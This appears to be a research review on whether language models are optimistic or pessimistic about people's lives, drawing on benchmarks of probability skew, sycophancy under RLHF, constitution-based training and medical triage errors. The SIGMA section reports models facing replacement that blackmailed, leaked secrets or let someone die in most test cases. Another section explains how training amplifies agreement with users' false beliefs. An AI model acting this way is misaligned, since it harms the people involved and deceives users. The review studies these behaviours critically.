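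These ratings are evidence against the idea that training text makes models exaggerate everything bad. They are much weaker evidence of what models believe about whole lives. A model could expect people to be delighted by a £10 win and also believe that most people rarely win anything. Losing £12 leaves a person's home, health and friends unchanged, whereas a serious illness or a divorce can change all of them at once. The prompts also asked each model to answer as a study participant, so the ratings describe how it said it would feel itself. Asking it to predict other people's feelings might produce different ratings.

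## Comparisons before and after post-training: optimism, agreement and caution

There is only weak evidence that post-training corrects any pessimism a model picked up from its training text, even though chatbots usually sound cheerful. Post-training changes how models estimate probabilities, but in opposite directions for different models, and the main measure of the change can't distinguish optimism from a tendency to give high numbers.

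Optimism about people's present lives makes drastic advice less likely, but optimism about whether a plan will succeed can have the opposite effect. In the earlier choice between the modest programme (a gain of 0.3 points) and the overhaul (a result of 8 or 4), suppose an advisor puts the present average at 6. If it gives the overhaul a 50% chance of success, it will recommend the modest programme, which would bring the average to 6.3, compared with an expected 6 for the overhaul. If post-training raised its estimate of that chance to 60%, the overhaul's expected result would be 6.4, and the advisor would recommend the overhaul instead.

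### Asking about success and failure separately

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tested models for optimism using 60 short scenarios they wrote about everyday life, studying, work projects, small businesses, health habits and public policy. They asked about each scenario in two separate conversations. In one scenario, a student who has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar is preparing for an exam. A model estimates the chance that the student passes in one conversation and the chance that the student doesn't in the other. The two answers should add up to 100%.

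They score each pair of answers with a measure they call Skew:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The part in brackets is the chance of success implied by the answer about failure. For example, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, so the Skew is 72 − 80 = −8. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. GPT-5.4 was pessimistic about this student, although its average Skew over all the scenarios was +10.0.

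Of the 16 models tested, 14 had a positive average Skew, ranging from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same developer, scored +6.1. When a scenario stated the probability outright, all the models repeated it correctly and the Skew disappeared.

A model's score changed little when Cho and Koshiyama translated the scenarios, and it kept the same sign when they reworded the instructions. Warning GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic lowered its average estimate only slightly, from 49.5% to 46.0%.

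The details of a scenario had a larger effect. In tests of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet, adding one favourable detail, such as a startup having kept several customers, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, while adding an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. A minister who mentions only a programme's early successes could therefore influence the advice more than the model's usual tilt does.

### Why a positive score may not mean optimism

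The formula for Skew can be rewritten as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so it measures only how far the sum of the two answers is above or below 100. Raising the estimate of failure therefore makes a model look more optimistic. A model would score +10 if it answered 70% for success and 40% for failure, or the reverse. A model that gave every plan a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure would score zero, although it would be extremely optimistic.

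Cho and Koshiyama notice part of this problem. They report separate averages for good and bad outcomes for six models, shown in the table, and say that GPT-5.4 mini inflates both instead of favouring good ones. The last column is the average of the chance of success each model gave directly and the chance implied by its answer about failure.

| Model | Chance of good outcome | Chance of bad outcome | Skew | Combined chance of good outcome |
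|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

On the combined measure, Sonnet is about as pessimistic as Haiku and Gemini Pro, although both of those count as optimistic by their Skew. All six models are close together, between 46% and 51%.

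Cho and Koshiyama conclude that Sonnet underrates good outcomes and doesn't overrate bad ones, because its average for good outcomes is well below 50% and its average for bad ones is close to it. But the scenarios are invented and have no true answers, so there is no reason to treat 50% as correct. If 43% of such plans succeeded, Sonnet would be right about success but would underestimate failure, and so be too optimistic.

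The scores do show that Sonnet's estimates depend on how a question is worded. On average, it gives a plan a 43% chance when asked whether it will succeed, but a 49% chance when asked whether it will fail, which implies a 51% chance of success. An advisor that answers this way could discourage one minister and reassure another about the same programme.

### Eleven models before and after post-training

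Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 base models with their chat versions. The two models in each pair have the same design and pretraining, so a difference between them should come from post-training.

| Model | Skew of base model | Skew of chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
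| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training raised the Skew score of every Llama model, made by Meta, by 15 to 41 points and lowered that of every Qwen model, made by Alibaba, by 6 to 16 points. If Skew measured optimism, this would mean that post-training reduced pessimism in the Llama models and increased it in the Qwen models. Five of the base models have negative scores and six have positive ones, so the table shows no shared pessimism that post-training would need to correct.

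Some of these changes can't be due to outlook alone. The Gemma chat model's score of +36.0 means its estimates of success and failure add up to 136% on average, as they would if it gave 68% to each. It seems to rate whatever it is asked about as likely. In six of the 11 pairs, the chat model's answers were further from adding up to 100% than the base model's. Without separate averages for good and bad outcomes, we can't tell how much of each change is optimism rather than inconsistency.

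Some base models also often failed to answer in the required format. Only about 11% of the Mistral base model's answers were usable, so we can learn very little from comparing it with its post-trained version. About 60% of the two Llama-3.1 base models' answers were usable, although Cho and Koshiyama found that the failures did not depend on whether the question was about a good or a bad outcome.

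They suggest that Alibaba's post-training may have rewarded truthfulness more and Meta's may have rewarded helpfulness more, but they haven't tested this. Models from one developer usually share training methods, so the five Qwen pairs are closer to one observation than to five independent ones. The results also may not carry over to newer models. The benchmark's most recent models include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are older than the Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna in Powdthavee's study of life satisfaction. Since Haiku and Sonnet have scores of opposite sign, we can't assume a developer's next model will resemble its last.

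### Recommending neither option

A high estimate of success doesn't necessarily lead a model to recommend acting. In a small pilot, Cho and Koshiyama gave seven non-Claude models ten scenarios. For each scenario, the models rated an action, such as a council approving a plan for bike lanes, from 0 (strongly recommend against) to 100 (strongly recommend for), and separately rated an alternative, such as postponing the plan for further study.

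Cho and Koshiyama scored these ratings with the same formula. Six of the seven models had negative scores, from about −13 to −70, which they interpret as caution. In another task, on how significant the opportunities and risks in a scenario were, all seven had positive scores, from +16 to +42. They take this to mean that the models pay more attention to opportunities. (They describe this task as a pair of ratings in one place and as a list of three factors in another.)

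Neither interpretation follows from the scores. GPT-5.4's score of −37.4 means its ratings of the two options add up to about 63. It could have rated approving the plan at 13 and further study at 50, or the other way round. The scores for opportunities and risks are ambiguous in the same way, since both can be significant.

A very low total is more informative. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings added up to about 30, so its average rating for acting can't have been higher than 30. Yet it had one of the highest scores on the probability questions, at +13.1. This supports the idea that a model's advice may not match its estimates. The actions in the pilot were fairly ordinary, though, such as cooking a harder recipe for guests. A model that gives these actions low ratings might rate resettling a town even lower, but the pilot didn't test that.

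### Approving weak research proposals

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgement of research plans with that of experts. They took 1,099 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and removed the results, leaving the hypothesis and the planned experiments. The conference's reviewers had rated 458 of the papers low for soundness and 641 high. The researchers then asked twelve models which proposals were sound.

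On average, the models approved 92% of the strong proposals but also 74% of the weak ones. Unlike the models, the reviewers had seen the results, so Ho and colleagues also had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models approved 65% of the proposals these researchers considered unsound.

Post-training made almost no difference in the one pair of models that Ho and colleagues compared. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rejected 19.0% of the weak proposals and approved 92.5% of the strong ones, while the chat version rejected 19.2% and approved 92.8%. If post-training had made the model lenient, the base version should have rejected more of the weak proposals. This result and the base model that rated small gains more strongly than equal losses both suggest that some of the positive tilt in chat models comes from pretraining, though one pair isn't enough to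 be sure.

The models may also have been applying a low standard rather than overrating the proposals. GPT-5.4 identified that one proposal for making a system more efficient had no plan to measure efficiency, but still called it sound. The model can detect a serious flaw, since its approval rate fell from 77% to 1% when Ho and colleagues gave 100 strong proposals datasets and measures from the wrong field.

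The results changed a lot when Ho and colleagues told the models to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong. The models approved only 20% of the weak proposals, but also only 36% of the strong ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every strong proposal. Here the two versions of Qwen differed, with the base version approving 3% of the strong proposals and the chat version 17%. Post-training may have made Qwen less likely to overreact to a strict instruction.

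Across the seven models that appear in both benchmarks, a model's Skew is almost uncorrelated (−0.05) with how many weak proposals it approves. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both have a Skew of +13.1, but Llama approved 98% of the weak proposals and GPT-5.4 mini approved 49%. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two supposedly pessimistic models, approved 72%. A developer couldn't use Skew to choose a model that would be sceptical of an ambitious reform.

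### Agreeing with a despairing user

The people who rate answers in post-training may prefer ones that agree with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how training can turn a small preference of this kind into a strong habit in the model. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of answers. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train the chat model to produce answers that score well.

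A mild preference among raters can produce a model that agrees most of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, the most common version of this method scores that answer higher by the logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(β × 0.41), where β is how strongly the training favours high scores. If β is 1, the odds are multiplied by 1.5, and a base model that agreed in 30% of its answers would agree in 39%. If β is 5, the odds are multiplied by 1.5^5, or about 7.6, and the same model would agree in 76%.

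The effect is much smaller if the base model rarely agrees. The same strong training would raise agreement from 1% to only 7%. It is therefore harder to train a model to agree with someone who denies a fact when the base model has high confidence in the correct answer. The same could apply to facts about how satisfied people are, if the base model has high confidence in those too.

Raters don't always reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers to factual questions in which the user suggested something false. For about 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the rest.

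This bias favors whatever opinion the user holds. An advisor would tend to give a cheerful answer to a mayor who boasts that everyone in town is thriving and a gloomy one to a resident who writes that everyone there is miserable. A tendency to agree is therefore no substitute for optimism, because it would make an advisor most pessimistic with people who already believe there is a crisis, and they may be the most willing to act on drastic advice.

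It's less clear what raters would prefer when a user is in despair. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people may favour answers that feel supportive. If someone writes that her life will never get better, a supportive answer could agree that things are terrible or promise that they will improve. Their experiments used factual questions, so they don't show which of these raters would prefer, and neither does OptimismBench. Cho and Koshiyama found that estimates moved by less than two points when the scenario was about "you" or a friend instead of a stranger, and they conclude that a tendency to please the user doesn't explain the scores. But none of these prompts included an opinion that the model could agree with.

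Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the score of any answer that endorses a false belief, just enough to keep the chat model from agreeing more often than its base model. To apply this to beliefs about well-being, developers would have to know which are false. If they too thought the average person was at 5 when the truth was 7, the penalty would discourage the model from agreeing with users who were right.

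### When training on tone changes beliefs

Experiments by Wu and colleagues, who trained models on short reactions to everyday events, suggest that it could be difficult to make a model sound warmer without changing what it believes. Even training on emotionally neutral replies made three models choose answers expressing the belief "worthy" 14 to 24 percentage points more often. Training on replies written from that belief added only another 5 to 17 points. Developers who train a model to sound calm and even-tempered could unintentionally make its beliefs about itself more positive.

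The training sentences didn't have to state a belief openly to affect the model. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on the half of the sentences that made the belief harder to guess, the total effect was smaller, but about the same proportion of it spread to other kinds of question. So removing openly pessimistic statements from the training examples might not stop a model from learning a pessimistic outlook.

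The training also affected the models' behaviour. Wu and colleagues compared models trained on reactions written from the belief "incapable" with models trained on the belief "capable". On factual questions that both could answer correctly, the "incapable" models chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often. They were also 9 to 14 points more likely to give up after being told an answer was wrong.

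If something similar happens to advisors, a confident tone could make them less likely to say that they don't know how people are doing. That would matter even if their estimates stayed the same, because the decision theory showed how much an advisor can gain by asking for a survey first. But an advisor with little confidence in itself might defer to people more.

During training, the instructions described the model as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When the models instead received standard assistant instructions, or none, 44% to 88% of the training's effect on their beliefs remained.

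The "worthy" result suggests that ordinary post-training could make models more positive, but doesn't show that this happens. Wu and colleagues used only about 340 artificial replies for each belief, whereas developers mix many kinds of examples. Also, nobody asked the models how satisfied the average person is.

### Written rules about respect and restraint

Post-training can also make a model more restrained without changing how it sees people's lives. According to Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, developers often train models to follow a document that sets out principles for their behaviour. Examples include OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A model trained to follow principles such as respecting people's decisions and avoiding irreversible steps could believe that a woman is miserable and still leave it to her to decide whether to take a new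 job.

We therefore can't infer optimism from mild advice. A model that rarely advises people to leave a partner may predict that the relationship will recover, or it may be following a rule about other people's choices. If a user or a company removes that rule, a model that was mild only because of it could start recommending drastic steps. A model with an accurate view of people's lives would be less likely to do so.

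Zhang and colleagues show how much a written document can change a model's behaviour. They adapted Claude's constitution into a document with chapters on being safe, ethical and helpful. The model Qwen3.6-27B used it to write pairs of practice dilemmas that differed in one important fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action. It then wrote and graded answers, and trained on the best ones.

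In tests, the model handled email for a company that planned to replace it, and had opportunities to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die. It acted unethically in 79% of cases before this training and 4% afterwards. When a user challenged its answer, it ended with the correct answer 84% of the time before the training and 86% afterwards.

Restraint can make a model less helpful. When the document covered only safety, the model misbehaved least, but its score on harmless tasks fell from 77 to 67 out of 100. When the document also included the chapter on helpfulness, the score stayed at 77. An advisor trained only to avoid harm might likewise fail to recommend a useful programme, and an observer could not tell whether the reason was caution or pessimism about the programme.

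A rule with an exception for emergencies would also depend on the model's view of the facts. Suppose a document tells an advisor to respect people's choices unless they are in serious danger. An advisor that understood a town accurately would leave its residents alone, but one that wrongly believed they were desperate could decide that the exception applied and recommend overriding them, while following the document exactly. Practising on pairs of cases would teach the advisor to respond to whether people are in danger, but wouldn't help if it was mistaken about that.

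Zhang and colleagues mostly tested the model's own actions rather than its advice. A model could refuse to blackmail anyone and still tell a minister to close a region's main industry within a month. To restrain an advisor, the rules would have to cover the actions it recommends as well as those it takes.

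## Medical triage experiments: telling a pessimistic estimate from a cautious threshold

Researchers can use triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, to test whether an advisor overestimates danger or is just cautious about it. Doctors can agree on how urgent a written case is before any model sees it, which provides a standard that OptimismBench's recommendation pilot lacked. Researchers can then ask a model how likely an emergency is and, in a separate conversation, what the patient should do.

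### When a patient should go to hospital

Suppose a patient needs emergency care with probability p, and missing an emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary referral to hospital. If an unnecessary referral has a cost of 1, keeping the patient at home has an expected cost of p × r, and referring her has an expected cost of 1 − p. Referral is better when p × r is greater than 1 − p, which is when

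p > 1 / (1 + r)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It is 0.10 if a missed emergency is nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and 0.50 if the two errors are equally bad.

In a hypothetical clinic that refers patients whose risk is above 0.10, a patient whose true risk is 0.05 should stay at home. Model A estimates her risk at 0.30 and refers patients above 0.25. Model B correctly estimates it at 0.05 but refers patients above 0.04.

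| Model | Advice now | Advice if given the true risk | Advice if given the clinic's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refer | Stay at home | Refer |
| B | Refer | Refer | Stay at home |

Both models over-escalate, but only A is pessimistic, and correcting the estimate changes only A's advice. A is also less cautious than the clinic, because its threshold of 0.25 implies that a missed emergency is only three times as bad as an unnecessary referral. If the clinic told A to use 0.10, A would still refer this patient and would start referring others.

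A model might overrate one patient's risk because it overestimates the risk among patients in general. Suppose 2% of the people who write in have an emergency, and this patient's symptoms are three times as common in emergencies as in other cases. Her risk is then about 6%. A model that had learned from text full of medical disasters might assume that 5% of people have an emergency. The same symptoms would then imply a risk of about 14%, and the model would refer her despite having interpreted her symptoms correctly.

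### Asking for the probability and the advice separately

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash. They ran each model at three levels of reasoning (how much it works through a problem before answering), for 18 configurations in all.

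Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote the cases for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The 1,248 variants differed in details such as the patient's race and sex. In one variant, a 58-year-old ex-smoker reports a single episode of painless red urine that morning but feels fine. The model gave the probability that he needed emergency care in one conversation, and in another it answered yes or no to whether he should go to the emergency department now. The request for a probability did not mention any decision or its consequences, so the model had little reason to adjust its estimate to fit its advice.

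Researchers can infer a model's threshold from its answers to many cases. If a model refers a patient whose risk it puts at 0.15 but not one at 0.10, it treats a missed emergency as roughly six to nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Real decisions are less consistent, so the researchers used a statistical model to find the single ratio of these two harms that best explained each configuration's decisions.

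When the prompt included no information about costs, the models gave missed emergencies moderately to strongly more weight than unnecessary visits. The ratio of the two weights differed widely between models and also changed with the level of reasoning. Two models, or one model at two levels of reasoning, could therefore agree about a patient's risk and still give her different advice.

After Yamin and colleagues estimated each configuration's threshold, the configuration's decisions generally agreed with its stated probabilities in 80% to 100% of cases. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because they fitted the threshold to the same decisions and because a case rated 0.01 or 0.95 will fall on the expected side of almost any threshold. Still, the agreement suggests that a model with inflated estimates and an unchanged threshold would refer more patients.

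The researchers then kept the cases the same but told the models that a missed emergency was anywhere from 100 times to one hundredth as bad as an unnecessary referral. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering generally followed these instructions closely. The Claude models adjusted their thresholds in the right direction, but by less than instructed. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models without reasoning barely changed their thresholds. For the more responsive models, a clinic could correct excessive caution by adding a sentence to the prompt, but that sentence would not correct a pessimistic estimate.

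The models were good at ranking patients by risk. In the main analysis, they gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. But most models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. Among cases they rated at 30%, for example, the share of real emergencies could be well above or below 30%. Poor calibration is not the same as pessimism, because the estimates can be too low as well as too high.

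Pessimistic risk estimates also make it harder to infer how bad a model considers a missed emergency compared with an unnecessary referral. Suppose a model states double the true risk but refers exactly the patients whose true risk is above 0.10. Its decisions are right for a clinic that considers a missed emergency nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral. But because it starts referring at a stated risk of 0.20, we would infer a ratio of only four and conclude that the model is less cautious than it is.

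Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could choose a model's threshold by testing the model on a sample of cases the hospital's clinicians have reviewed. With a threshold of 0.20, the model that doubles every risk would refer the right patients. But its risk estimates would still be too high, so a health minister who asked it how many people were seriously ill would get too high a number.

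This method also assumes that a model's stated probability is the one that guides its advice. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a strict test that checks whether anything else about a case affects the model's decision once we know its stated probability. In medical diagnosis tasks, the stated probabilities often failed this test, though the failures were small for the strongest models. Even so, models frequently became more likely to diagnose an illness as their stated risk rose.

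Asking models about their priorities works less well. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout decided whether patients had conditions such as diabetes or heart disease. All three struggled to describe the priorities that best explained their own decisions. We therefore can't distinguish a pessimistic advisor from a cautious one just by asking whether it is being careful.

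### Too much care for minor complaints

Models often recommend more care than doctors do. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten physicians with five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. For each case, the physicians and models judged whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, and needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, though the pattern varied by model and question. DeepSeek-R1-32B, for example, often recommended unnecessary care but also often failed to recommend care that patients needed.

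The comparison favours the physicians somewhat because nearly every case had only three physicians' answers, so each physician's answer helped set the standard for judging it. The researchers also rewrote the cases, changing or removing the patient's gender or making the tone more emotional or more anxious, while trying to keep the medical situation the same. The models became more prone to recommend unnecessary care, which the physicians' advantage can't explain. With emotional wording, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points from its original 91.7%.

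Some rewrites may have accidentally changed the medical facts, so the researchers separately analyzed the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. Averaged over all the rewrites, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and DeepSeek's by 14.2. The effect of tone is relevant to the worry about gloomy text, but the models gave only recommendations, not probabilities. The results therefore don't show whether a model took a patient's distress as evidence of serious illness or kept the same estimate and lowered its threshold for someone who sounded frightened.

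Advice can also make people more alarmed for reasons unrelated to the advisor's estimate. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people without medical training what they would do about symptoms described to them, before and after seeing a computer's advice. Of the 299 who saw advice from ChatGPT, 13% switched to more urgent care and 4% to less urgent care. In cases that people could treat themselves, the share in this group who chose to do so fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. That share rose from 13.1% to 36.9% among people who saw results from Ada, a symptom-checking app.

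In separate interviews, some participants said they would see a doctor quickly because the possible causes they had read about were so varied or so serious. An advisor can therefore cause alarm by listing every possibility, even if it assigns the serious ones a very low probability. The trial took place in March 2024, so it is weak evidence of how current models phrase their advice.

### Emergencies that models miss

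ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, made serious errors in the opposite direction. Ramaswamy and colleagues had it choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), it told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two. It also recommended too much care in 64.8% of responses to cases that were safe to monitor at home. In those responses it usually suggested a scheduled appointment, and it never sent these patients to the emergency department.

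A model that overrated every danger would be unlikely to miss half the emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health tended to choose the middle of the scale, much as other models underestimated how widely life satisfaction varies. But random mistakes would also produce too much care for the mildest cases and too little for the most urgent, because errors at each end of the scale can only go one way.

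The figure for missed emergencies comes from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health flagged the patient's slightly high carbon dioxide, an early sign of poor breathing, but then concluded that this didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. It missed no emergencies in 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery.

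Yamin and colleagues argue that much of the problem lay in how ChatGPT Health weighed missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals. It reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, which was good at ranking these cases by risk. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals.

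Their explanation is incomplete, as they partly acknowledge. At the same low rate of unnecessary referrals, GPT-5-mini's probabilities could have been used to catch more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did. GPT-5-mini's default decisions also implied that it gave more weight to missed emergencies than to unnecessary visits. Estimates that were too low could be part of the cause. A model with a threshold of 0.20 treats a missed emergency as four times as bad as an unnecessary visit, but it will still miss an emergency if it estimates the probability at 0.15. ChatGPT Health's undisclosed instructions may also have made it behave differently from the underlying model.

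Newer models also miss emergencies, though less often. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots for *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. Of the 50 questions that described emergencies, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency for 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash for 16% and Grok 4.1 for 22%. The chatbots recommended too much urgency for 5% to 7% of all 150 questions. These errors all came from the 100 less urgent questions, since emergencies already have the highest urgency level, so the rate for those 100 was 8% to 11%. ChatGPT-5.5 was therefore about as likely to understate an emergency as to overstate a less urgent problem.

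*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) reports the most extreme result. GPT-4o mini recommended too little urgency in 99.7% to 100% of its answers to urgent cases written in Japanese, depending on the settings. For a sudden severe headache, or a swollen face with throat discomfort, its most common recommendation was self-care. However, Harada had told the model to behave as a layperson, not a clinician, so it may have been predicting what an ordinary person would do instead of recommending what they should do. The urgent cases also came from only six scenarios, and Harada set the acceptable answers from the literature on emergency care without having clinicians judge each case.

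Users may not be able to spot such errors from a model's confidence. *ELICITED* (2026) reports that models can assign patients who belong in the two most urgent levels to the two least urgent without a corresponding drop in confidence.

### Why the results differ

The same model can look alarmist or complacent depending on the cases it is tested on. Suppose a model misses 10% of emergencies and recommends too much care in 10% of other cases. In a test like Xiao and colleagues', with 50 emergencies among 150 questions, it would miss five emergencies and recommend too much care ten times. Among 1,000 members of the public, including 20 with an emergency, it would miss two emergencies and recommend too much care 98 times.

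Researchers also define errors differently. Harada counted an ordinary clinic visit as acceptable for a mild complaint, and found no serious over-triage. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted an unnecessary appointment as over-triage. Under Harada's definition, ChatGPT Health's error rate for cases that were safe to monitor at home would have been zero instead of 64.8%, because it sent none of those patients to the emergency department.

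*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) uses a definition that also covers missing information. Someone who writes only that she feels dizzy hasn't said enough for a model to choose a level of care, so the correct response is to ask questions. Eleven models asked questions in only 19% of such cases. Most often, they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. An advisor that makes this mistake might have accurate beliefs and weigh the possible errors reasonably but underestimate the value of finding out more, like the imagined government that starts an overhaul without a survey.

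The benchmark contains 269 test messages, and the models answered each one with and without an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The table shows how often five of the eleven models recommended too much or too little.

| Model | Too much, no instruction | Too much, with instruction | Too little, no instruction | Too little, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.4% | 21.2% | 5.6% | 14.9% |
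| GPT-5.5 | 34.9% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 4.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 29.0% | 29.7% | 29.0% | 8.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 25.7% | 25.7% | 41.6% | 23.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 7.1% | 11.2% | 56.5% | 42.8% |

Without the instruction, eight of the eleven models recommended too much care more often than too little, but Gemini Pro and HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, did the reverse. The instruction made GPT-5.5 recommend more care and Claude Haiku less. It more likely changed how the models turned an estimate into advice than how ill they thought these people were, because one short instruction seems unlikely to have shifted their estimates in opposite directions. However, Hua and colleagues didn't ask for estimates. They also capped answers at roughly 225 words, which may have cut off some recommendations, and used GPT-5.5 to classify what each answer told the user to do. Two human reviewers agreed with its classifications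 95% and 85% of the time.

The answer format also affects how well models triage. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave smaller models the ChatGPT Health cases and had them either pick a lettered option or answer in their own words. Answering in their own words raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B by 17 percentage points but lowered that of the larger Gemma 3 12B by 10. In the team's earlier tests, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recognised an asthma emergency in 0% to 24% of lettered answers but in all free-text answers. The asthma errors that dominate the ChatGPT Health results may therefore be partly due to the lettered format.

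Fraile Navarro and colleagues could also tell emergencies from other cases almost perfectly by examining the models' internal activity during processing of the patient's description, whichever answer format the models were about to use. The signal was weaker when the models chose a letter. These results don't prove that the models used the information, but they show how a model's advice can be wrong even when its internal activity distinguishes an emergency from other cases.

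### Why a clinic's threshold may not suit a government

The triage experiments support the claim that a model's estimates affect its advice, at least when it answers a yes-or-no question about one patient. They don't show that models are generally pessimistic about patients, and they give little indication of what a model would recommend to a minister.

The harm from each kind of error can differ greatly even within medicine. Yamin and colleagues note that a crowded emergency department, a remote clinic, an anxious parent and a public-health payer may reasonably want different trade-offs. In their rules for strokes and heart attacks, hospitals deliberately accept false alarms because an unnecessary examination is usually much less harmful than a missed emergency. A model may have learned this caution from medical text without any belief that most patients are seriously ill.

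An unnecessary overhaul of a country's institutions could harm millions of people. If it were four times as bad as failing to carry out a needed one, r would be 0.25 and the threshold 0.80. An advisor that applied the clinic's threshold of 0.10 would recommend the overhaul on far too little evidence. Such a low threshold would be reckless here, though it is cautious in a clinic because the stronger response there is safer.

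Referring a patient is also more like commissioning a survey than starting an overhaul. She can usually refuse to go to the hospital, and if she goes, a doctor there examines her and can send her home. Citizens can't opt out of a national reform so easily, and the government may be unable to reverse it.

The triage formula also uses a fixed harm for each error, whatever the model believes about the patient's risk. In policy, a belief about people's present lives can change those harms. In the earlier example, an advisor that rated people's lives at 5 instead of 7 needed only a 32.5% chance of success to prefer the overhaul, down from 82.5%. The advisor would appear to have a low threshold, but correcting its estimate of people's lives would raise the threshold again.

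## Audits of the advice models give on policy and personal life

So far, little evidence suggests that language models give more drastic advice than people do. Studies of policy advice have mostly measured whether the models' advice worked or matched people's choices, and hardly ever how drastic it was. In a comparison of relationship advice, four small models were much less likely than users of an online forum to tell people to leave.

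### Models as policymakers

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, had models manage travel between American states in a simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic from April to December 2020. In the main experiment, each of five states had its own model, which received figures on infections, deaths and travel and exchanged messages with the other models. A model could decide when travellers arrived but not how many came in total. For example, if 80,000 people were due to arrive from another state over eight weeks, the model could admit 5,000 in the first week and 15,000 in the fourth, instead of 10,000 every week.

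Some of the schedules were "strict-first", with few arrivals in the early weeks and more later. Mississippi's model used this schedule for Texas, where infections were growing fastest, and spread arrivals from the other three states more evenly. Texas's model often did the opposite and scheduled more early arrivals from Mississippi and Arizona. A strict-first schedule admits exactly as many people as a relaxed one, although it sounds severe.

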